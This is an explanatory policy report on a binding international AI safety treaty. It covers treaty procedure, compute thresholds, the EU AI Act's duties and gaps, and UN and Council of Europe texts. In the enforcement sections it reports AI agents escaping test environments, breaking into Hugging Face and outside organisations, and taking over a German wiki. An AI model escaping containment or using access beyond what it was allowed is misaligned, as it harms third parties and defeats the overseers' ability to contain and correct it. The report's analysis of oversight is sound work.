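# A Binding International Treaty on AI Safety

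## What a binding treaty is and what an AI treaty would regulate

A binding international treaty on AI safety would be a written agreement in which states take on legal duties about how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. States have made such treaties about nuclear tests, chemical weapons and the ozone layer. No treaty today limits how powerful AI systems may become across the countries that build them. Some proposals would prohibit further increases in capability, while others would allow them under common tests and safeguards. Some people who take the risks seriously think a treaty is the wrong tool.

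The proposals mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One worry is loss of control. Developers might build a system that pursues aims nobody intended and that they can no longer correct or switch off. This worry is greatest for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, because each generation could arrive before people had understood the last. A separate worry is misuse, since a model that follows its user's instructions perfectly can still help that user attack a power grid or make a pathogen. Leading developers themselves warned about both dangers in 2026. Both dangers also cross borders, so a country can be harmed by a system it neither built nor licensed.

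Competition makes these dangers an argument for a treaty and not just for better national laws. A company that pauses for six months of testing may lose customers and staff to its rivals. A government that orders all its companies to pause may lose a military or economic lead to a rival country whose systems remain as dangerous as before. A rule binding both countries could remove that disadvantage, provided each has grounds to believe the other is complying.

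### How a treaty comes to bind

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) contains most of the rules for making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. The United States never ratified the convention, but *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) explains that American courts and the executive branch still treat much of it as customary law, which arises when states follow a practice consistently and out of a sense of legal duty. One witness told a Senate committee in 2016 that senators reject this view on important points.

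Governments first negotiate the treaty's text through representatives, who need written authority unless they are presidents, prime ministers or foreign ministers. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless they choose another rule. Elsewhere, every state that took part in the drafting must consent. Adoption settles the wording but does not oblige any state to carry it out.

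The next step is signature. Negotiators can agree that signature alone binds a state, but most modern treaties require a further step. When they do, a signature authenticates the text and shows that the state is willing to continue the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Until a signatory makes clear that it will not join, it must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that signed a cap on training runs and then rushed through an enormous run before ratifying would arguably violate that duty, though lawyers could dispute how far the duty extends.

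By ratifying a treaty, a state confirms to the others that it accepts the treaty as law. Each country decides for itself who may ratify. In the United States, the president may do so only with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that the text goes first to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can decline to act on it. A treaty can remain there from one Congress to the next. Senators may amend the text or attach reservations by simple majority, but the final resolution needs two thirds, so 34 senators can block it when all 100 are present. Arthur Rynearson stressed in an interview for the U.S. Senate that even a successful vote does not oblige the president to ratify.

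Treaties in the American sense, which need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, make up less than 7 percent of the country's international agreements since the era of the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Most of the others are executive agreements, which presidents conclude under a statute, an earlier treaty or their own constitutional authority, and which also bind the United States internationally. An AI agreement could therefore be a treaty in international law without a two-thirds vote, although American courts have not resolved whether some subjects must go to the Senate. By either route, limits on private companies would probably also need an act of Congress, because many treaty provisions have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them.

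In China, the State Council, or cabinet, negotiates and concludes international agreements under the 1990 law on the procedure for concluding treaties, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes as *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its sessions, then decides whether to ratify political treaties, treaties that conflict with existing Chinese law and any others that the parties have made subject to ratification. The president ratifies in accordance with that decision. Withdrawal follows the same procedure. China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* (2022) reports that the State Council added detailed measures in October 2022. Officials must now report treaties that affect vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before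 concluding them, and a limit on frontier AI would almost certainly qualify. The decisive political judgement in Beijing therefore probably comes before signature, whereas an American president can sign a treaty that the Senate never votes on.

A state may try to join a treaty on altered terms by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state. Negotiators can forbid reservations, and even where they do not, a state may not make one that is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. The Vienna Convention has a stricter rule for treaties among a few states where each consented only because the whole text would apply to all. A reservation to such a treaty needs every party's acceptance. A training limit among the handful of countries with frontier AI developers would probably fall under that rule, since exempting one country would undo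 the bargain for the rest.

A treaty enters into force when the conditions in its text are met, for example after twenty ratifications or after ratification by particular states. If the text sets no conditions, all the negotiating states must first consent to be bound. In an AI treaty, the entry-into-force clause would matter as much as the limits themselves. If only a few ratifications were required, the treaty could start without the United States or China and so miss most frontier AI development. Requiring both to ratify would give each of them a veto. Governments can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force.

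From then on, the parties must perform the treaty in good faith, and they may not use domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. Other states have no duties under the treaty unless they consent to them. A party may withdraw on the terms set in the treaty. If there are none, it may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A shorter notice period would make it easier to recruit cautious governments, but it would also make breakout easier, which means leaving or breaking an agreement to gain a decisive lead before others can respond. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty.

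### Texts that resemble treaties

Governments often sign documents that look like treaties but create no legal duties. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has been working on how to tell the two apart. Its drafting committee agreed in 2026 that the answer depends on what the participants intended, as its chair reported in Fife (2026), *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026) quotes the committee's provisional conclusions, under which an express clause that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to identify the participants' intention. The committee wrote "normally" because drafters sometimes contradict themselves, for instance by placing such a clause beside a procedure for settling legal disputes. A document's title matters little, so a memorandum of understanding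 can be a treaty.

Precise wording is another sign that an agreement is binding. American officials apply criteria from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), which gives a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of one too vague to bind. A promise to develop AI responsibly is similarly vague. A promise to conduct no training run above a stated number of operations is precise enough, but it would bind only if the parties intended it to.

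A political declaration is a statement that states or companies sign without taking on legal duties, so a government does not break the law by ignoring one. The same American rules cite the Final Act of the Helsinki Conference on security in Europe as an example. Declarations can still put moral and political pressure on signatories, and negotiators sometimes use one as a first draft of a later treaty.

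General Assembly resolutions come from a broader membership but, in most cases, have no more legal force. Article 10 of the UN Charter allows the Assembly to discuss matters and make recommendations (United Nations University, *Assembly for Peace Handbook*, 2024). Security Council resolutions, however, can be binding when the Council adopts them under Chapter VII of the Charter (The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, *Soft Law*). The United States and China each hold a veto in the Council, so it could not impose AI limits on either against its will.

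An oral understanding between leaders is harder to classify. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, but it doesn't affect any legal force that unwritten ones have. Under the U.S. Code of Federal Regulations, an oral arrangement counts as an international agreement if both sides intended legal obligations and the terms are specific and significant enough. The agency that made it must then put it in writing. Without an agreed text, each government can later give its own account of what its leader promised.

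Domestic law can also bind foreign companies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to those that place their models on the EU market. Such a law may have inspectors and fines that many treaties lack. However, it does not bind the American or Chinese government, and the legislature that passed it can weaken it without other countries' consent.

So the legal label tells only part of the story, and four questions are more useful for comparing texts:

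1. Whom does it bind?
2. What must they do?
3. Who checks?
4. What follows a breach?

A treaty can do badly on these criteria. If its parties promise only to cooperate on AI safety, with no inspector and no consequence for failure, the treaty is law but does not restrain them. A domestic statute may do well on the last three criteria but bind only companies that want to sell in one market.

### What the rules could cover

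A treaty must also set out what its parties have to do, and it could regulate any of several things developers need to make a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists the technical inputs as data, algorithms and computing power, all of which require skilled people. Rules could cover chips, for instance through an international register of their owners. They could cover training runs, which governments might license, limit or forbid above a certain size. They could also cover earlier research, such as experiments aimed at recursive self-improvement. Research is the hardest of these activities to police because a promising idea can begin with a few people and a modest number of chips.

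A treaty could also regulate finished models. It could require tests before release or protection against theft, and it could restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run or modify. Finally, states could prohibit particular uses, such as giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Rules on use help prevent misuse by people who obey the law or whom the authorities can catch. They offer less protection against loss of control, which could begin inside a developer's data centre before the public has used the model.

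Much of the discussion centres on training runs because their size is measurable. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A simple estimate is:

**training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × training time in seconds**

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 percent utilisation, meaning that the run achieves 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

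A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer in the example would reach it in just under three days, while a developer with 1,000 of the same chips would need more than nine months. Developers with large clusters therefore cross a threshold quickly and most small laboratories stay below it, but a small laboratory could still reach a large total by training for longer. Treaty drafters would also have to define carefully how compute is counted. Chips run faster on less precise arithmetic, and much of a model's ability may come from further training after the main run. If that later training did not count, developers would have a reason to move work into it.

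Chips are easier to count than software because they are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues point out that frontier training is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw large amounts of power. A supplier can refuse to sell a chip, a government can seize one, and a chip can be in only one place at a time. A model file or an algorithm can be copied in full while the owner keeps the original, so nobody could list every copy. A small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits, so a regulator can begin with a few factories and follow their products.

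Counting chips measures danger only indirectly. Sastry and colleagues warned in early 2024 that some specialised models could be dangerous with little compute, and that better algorithms and hardware would erode compute-based controls. A fixed FLOP limit in a treaty would therefore permit more capable models every year, unless the parties had also agreed on a way to lower it. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a further difficulty, since the second model may gain much of the first one's ability with far less training compute. Sastry and colleagues also saw dangers in the controls themselves, including leaks of commercial secrets and too much power for whoever runs the system. They recommended confining the rules to industrial-scale computing and revisiting them periodically.

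## What the EU AI Act requires and where its reach ends

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts legal duties on companies that build frontier AI and enforces them with fines. It is an EU statute, in force since 1 August 2024, and is based on the Union's power to make rules for its internal market. It therefore binds companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are headquartered (see the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*), but not foreign governments. People often confuse it with the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty drawn up by a different organisation.

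Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a longer set of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. Chapter V, on general-purpose models, matters most for a treaty because it covers the models themselves, however customers use them.

### Duties on model developers

Every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 54, a company outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

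Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model poses this risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold and change the threshold without a new law.

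The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, partly address the worry that developers will shift work into later stages of training. Recital 111 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data towards a model's total training compute. It does not mention the compute used to train the stronger model in distillation, where one model is trained on the outputs of another.

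Crossing the threshold triggers duties, but it does not make further training unlawful. A developer may train a model with a hundred times as much compute if it meets the requirements in Article 55 of the *EU AI Act*:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and mitigate systemic risks to the Union
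- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that developers must address, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. But Article 55 of the Act does not state how much risk is too much, or which test result should stop a release.

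A code of practice gives more detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary. Companies that do not sign must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance, according to the text of activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The code's deadline for reporting incidents is five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they create no presumption of conformity, so signing does not prove compliance.

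In August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta publicly refused to sign. No major Chinese developer had signed by then.

### The timetable after the digital omnibus

The amending regulation, known as the digital omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties on high-risk uses, which would otherwise have started six days later. According to its recitals, the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. 高 (2026) noted in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance.

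The omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. It widened the AI Office's remit to cover AI in the largest online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, AI systems that a corporate group builds on its own models. It also added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
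|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against those developers, including fines; most transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
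| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

In December 2026, a company selling a new frontier model in Europe already has to meet all of Chapter V, but a hospital supplier with a high-risk diagnostic tool may have until August 2028 to meet the requirements for that tool.

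### Powers and enforcement so far

The AI Office could not penalise model developers during the first year of their duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92 and seek corrective measures under Article 93. Those measures can include restricting a model's availability in the EU, withdrawing it or recalling it. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

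The AI Office's technical capacity is small relative to these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The omnibus calls on the Commission to give the office adequate resources but sets no minimum number of staff.

The first cases arose from accidents during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). In a separate incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*,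 Reuters).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received requests (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In September, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalls "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission had not announced a fine, a recall or a finding of breach in any of these cases.

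Incident reporting has already exposed a weakness in the law. OpenAI filed no formal report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Soares says the Act required one. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be. The definition in Article 3 depends on results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. If an agent escapes its test environment and harms nobody, the company may therefore not have to report it, even though regulators worried about loss of control would most want to hear about such a case. OpenAI did file a report about agents that took over a German wiki, but The Next Web found that nobody had explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy, since no one had shown measurable harm.

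### What falls outside the Act

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, a developer that sells the same model to an army and to European businesses still has duties for its civilian sales. But an army could commission its own frontier system and keep it outside the Act. A treaty between rival powers would have to deal with such systems, since each side would suspect the other of moving its most dangerous work into military projects.

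Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market from the Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) has a similar exception. The Act still covers testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters had planned trials in mind, and it is not clear that the provision applies to an agent that breaks out of a laboratory.

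The Commission prefers a broader interpretation. It told Soares that the duties on the most advanced models apply across their "entire lifecycle", starting with the large pre-training run. Article 55 gives this some support by requiring developers to address risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry disagreed in comments relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026): "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." A Commission official, speaking anonymously, said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could act if a model escaped and affected the EU market, which the official believed had happened with Hugging Face.

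The two articles can be reconciled for a model that a company later sells in Europe. Once the model is on the market, the regulator can ask how the company handled risks during development. The broad reading is much harder to defend for a model that never reaches the market, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts an AI system into service. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty.

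A company can also choose not to serve Europe. A laboratory in Texas or Shenzhen could train a model, use it to design a better successor and release neither in the EU. The Act would have little or no authority over that work, even though it is the process that people who fear recursive self-improvement want to control.

### One model, from training to sale

If the developer from the earlier calculation were in the United States and used its 100,000 chips to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a run at the same speed as before would pass the EU threshold after 2.9 days and end after 8.7 days.

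If the developer intends to sell the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. According to Recital 112, companies plan large runs in advance, so the two weeks probably begin before training does. If they began only when the run passed the threshold, the notice could arrive more than a week after training had finished. A developer with no plans to sell in Europe probably doesn't have to notify the Commission. But plans can change, and the Act does not explain how a regulator would establish what the company originally intended.

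If the developer keeps the model for its own staff, who all work in the United States and use it only to write research code, the articles of the Act seem to impose no duties. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that the exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that developers of such models always have duties. The developer could answer that a recital helps to interpret the articles and cannot extend them to a model with no connection to the EU market. The second argument looks stronger, though no court has decided the point.

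If engineers in the developer's Dublin office then started using the model through an internal coding assistant, the company would arguably have put an AI system into service in the Union for its own use, which would count as placing the underlying model on the market. The exemption for internal use is unavailable above the threshold, so the full duties would probably apply before the developer had any European customers. They could also apply if the model stayed in America but was used for work essential to a product that Europeans buy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* covers such internal processes, along with those that affect people's rights in the Union. It is less clear how essential the work must be. Screening every answer of a chatbot sold in France would surely qualify, but helping an engineer fix one of the chatbot's bugs might not.

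If the model escapes during a test in the United States and damages a server in Germany, the developer might have to report the incident under the Commission's view but have no duty to do so under Scannell's. Other laws, such as those on computer crime, could still apply.

Finally, the developer offers the model to European customers, which removes most of the uncertainty. The developer must have a representative in the EU, complete its documentation, publish the training summary and meet all four requirements of Article 55. If it signed the code, it must also have prepared a safety and security report on the model. It does not need a licence. The developer assesses the risks first, and the AI Office can review that assessment later. If the office found the model too dangerous, it could remove the model from the European market, but the developer could still use it in the United States to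 train its next model.

### Whether EU rules spread abroad

Supporters of the Act often hope it will shape conduct well beyond Europe. Companies tend to apply EU rules everywhere because making separate versions of a product costs more, and governments tend to copy those rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". On the day enforcement became possible, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, called the Commission the world's most prominent AI regulator. If its rules already governed how American and Chinese laboratories train their models, a treaty would have less to add.

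The effects of some duties should spread beyond Europe with little effort. A developer usually serves much the same model on several continents, so finding and removing a dangerous capability for European customers removes it for others too. Better protection against theft also extends beyond Europe. The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic on the code are consistent with this, as is OpenAI's incident report. But both companies had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law, and the code draws on practices that such companies had already adopted. Their signatures show that they accept the rules as a condition of doing business in Europe. Showing a Brussels effect would require examples of tests or security measures that they introduced worldwide because of the Act, and there is little public evidence of these.

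Developers can also treat the European market separately. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from companies based in the EU, citing unpredictable European regulation. Data protection law was a large part of that dispute, so the episode is weak evidence about the AI Act itself. But it shows that a large American company may choose to leave Europeans out rather than adopt European rules everywhere.

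The evidence from China is weaker still. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, though some American states have since passed their own. China's first binding rules on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, a year before the Act entered into force, so China was not simply copying the EU. Chinese companies that sell in Europe must follow the Act there, but that does not show whether they train or test differently at home.

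The Act's standards require developers to test, secure and report on their models. They set no maximum for training compute and do not prohibit recursive self-improvement, so even if every developer worldwide adopted them, a treaty that limited either would have to create those rules from scratch.

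## What UN resolutions, the Council of Europe convention and summit declarations require

Governments have also negotiated international texts on AI, some backed by far more countries than the EU AI Act. The best known are resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. People who cite "the 2023 UN resolution on AI" could mean any of three resolutions, one of which dates from 2024.

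### Three resolutions from one session

Much of the confusion comes from the numbering, because all resolutions from the Assembly's 78th session, which ran from September 2023 to September 2024, have numbers beginning with 78. Resolution 78/213, the UN General Assembly's *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023), came first, on 19 December 2023. AI is only one of the technologies it covers. UN records show that the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Czechia submitted the text with Mexico, South Africa, the Maldives and the Netherlands, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

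Three days later, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It concerns weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Klare (2023) reported in *UN to Address Autonomous Weapons Systems* that Austria led the work on the draft, which called for a comprehensive study by the Secretary-General. The Assembly also affirmed that existing international law applies to these weapons, but it did not require any government to give them up.

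The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in general, 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, on 21 March 2024. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American representative introduced it and spoke of the "many existential challenges" that AI poses. The draft circulated ten days earlier had 55 sponsors, not including China. By the day of adoption, it had more than 120, including China.

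The Assembly adopted this text without a vote too, which means only that no country asked for one. A government may let a resolution through because it agrees with the text or because the text places no burden on it.

### The wording of resolution 78/265

The UN General Assembly uses softer verbs than the "shall" usually found in treaties. It "resolves" to bridge digital divides and to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which sets aims for the Assembly itself. It "encourages" member states to develop rules "where appropriate" and in line with their "national priorities and circumstances", "calls upon" them to help poorer countries gain access to AI, and "urges" them to share good practice on data.

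In the fifth paragraph, which comes closest to a prohibition, the Assembly calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. The paragraph covers use, so it would not apply to a model still in training. Each government judges for itself which risks are undue.

Much of the resolution's sixth paragraph overlaps with Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The Assembly encourages testing and risk mitigation before release, channels for reporting incidents, and investment in security. A company that ignores Article 55 may be fined, but the resolution provides for no inspectors or penalties, and a government that ignores the sixth paragraph doesn't have to explain why. The resolution also has no compute threshold, so it makes the same recommendations for frontier models as for simple systems such as spam filters.

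The resolution does not cover military AI. Its preamble limits its scope to systems "in the non-military domain", so a defence ministry could train an extremely dangerous model without acting against any of its paragraphs. The EU AI Act has a similar gap, but the Union has limited powers over its members' armies. That reason does not apply to the General Assembly, which discusses disarmament every year. Leaving military AI out presumably made a broad consensus easier to reach.

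The International Court of Justice accepted in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a General Assembly resolution may help to show that a customary rule exists or is emerging, depending on its content and the conditions of its adoption. Resolution 78/265 would be poor evidence for any such rule on frontier AI, because states that only encourage one another to test models have given little sign that they regard testing as a legal duty.

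The sponsors mostly wanted the text to help spread AI more widely. They tied it to the UN's development goals, and the fourth paragraph includes helping developing countries "harness data and compute resources". A treaty that capped training compute would face objections from governments that read this as a promise of more computing power. A high cap might satisfy them, because few countries have any prospect of a frontier training run. Controls on who may buy chips would be harder to reconcile with that reading.

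### Capacity building, the Compact and the scientific panel

China led the next resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. More than 140 countries sponsored it, including the United States. It recommends international cooperation to help developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, and calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. Chinese officials use similar language when they object to American export controls on chips. The United States could support the resolution because it didn't require any change to those controls.

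In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a wide-ranging set of pledges on technology, as part of resolution 79/1. Its wording is firmer than that of resolution 78/265, and it often uses "we commit" and "we will". But the Compact is an annex to a General Assembly resolution, so its pledges are political rather than legal commitments. Its main pledges on AI were to set up a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments, and the United Nations traces both bodies to the Compact.

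Resolution 79/325 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts over American objections. They assess published research and report every year. Their reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and must not cover military AI. The panel can therefore warn governments about a danger but cannot recommend a particular treaty to deal with it.

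The panel already warned in June 2026 that AI could do "catastrophic harm" with or without a malicious user, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The warning covers both loss of control and misuse, and it comes from a body that almost every government helped to create. A government that rejects a treaty can no longer easily argue that only activists or companies take these risks seriously.

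The annual meeting, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lasts up to two days, and its agenda includes safe AI, human rights and open-source development, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The organisers did not intend it to produce a treaty, as GDN Online noted at the time.

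The session produced a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. A chairs' summary records what its authors heard and does not commit the delegations. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise for development, but governments must weigh it against the risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit.
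- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout a system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

None of these is about loss of control or how capable a model may become. The emphasis is understandable, because most of the participating countries have no frontier developer and have a more immediate interest in access to the technology. It also suggests that a treaty limiting frontier AI is unlikely to begin in the Dialogue, whose next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

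### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

Some governments wanted to go further after the escapes from testing in the summer of 2026. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cites AI systems that had got around testing safeguards. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. The call does not make testing mandatory, but it is far more specific than any request in the Assembly's resolutions.

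Two days later, members of the Security Council heard similar requests from scientists and companies. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with systems that let states assess frontier models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports these proposals. The Council could in theory have made one of them binding, but its members had met for briefings.

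On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that governments needed common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks".

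A framework need not be a treaty, and Guterres seems to have chosen the word deliberately. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in the same speech to the Council he repeated his call for a "legally binding instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. He did not use that phrase for frontier AI. Member states could meet his request with a treaty, or with a political declaration and a voluntary testing network.

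The deadline looks hard to meet with any binding agreement. A Secretary-General can ask for negotiations, but member states have to start them, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The Dialogue will meet for only two days before November 2027. Autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent, since Guterres was still asking governments to begin negotiating nearly three years after resolution 78/241. But no comparable series of accidents had pushed governments to act on autonomous weapons, and a small group of countries could move faster than the full UN.

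The Barbados summit's text shows how far priorities differ. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Their closing statement, the *Bridgetown Call to Action*, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Many governments' support for limits on frontier AI may depend on an offer of such investment or computing power.

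### The Council of Europe convention

The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* is a binding treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. Those states, the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, drafted it between 2022 and 2024. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. As a framework convention, it sets general duties and leaves most of the detail to each country's own law.

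Its core duty is to make sure that activities in the life of an AI system are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under the more specific articles, each party must:

- keep measures in place for transparency, accountability, equality and privacy
- give people a way to complain when an AI system has seriously affected their rights
- identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law
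- consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban

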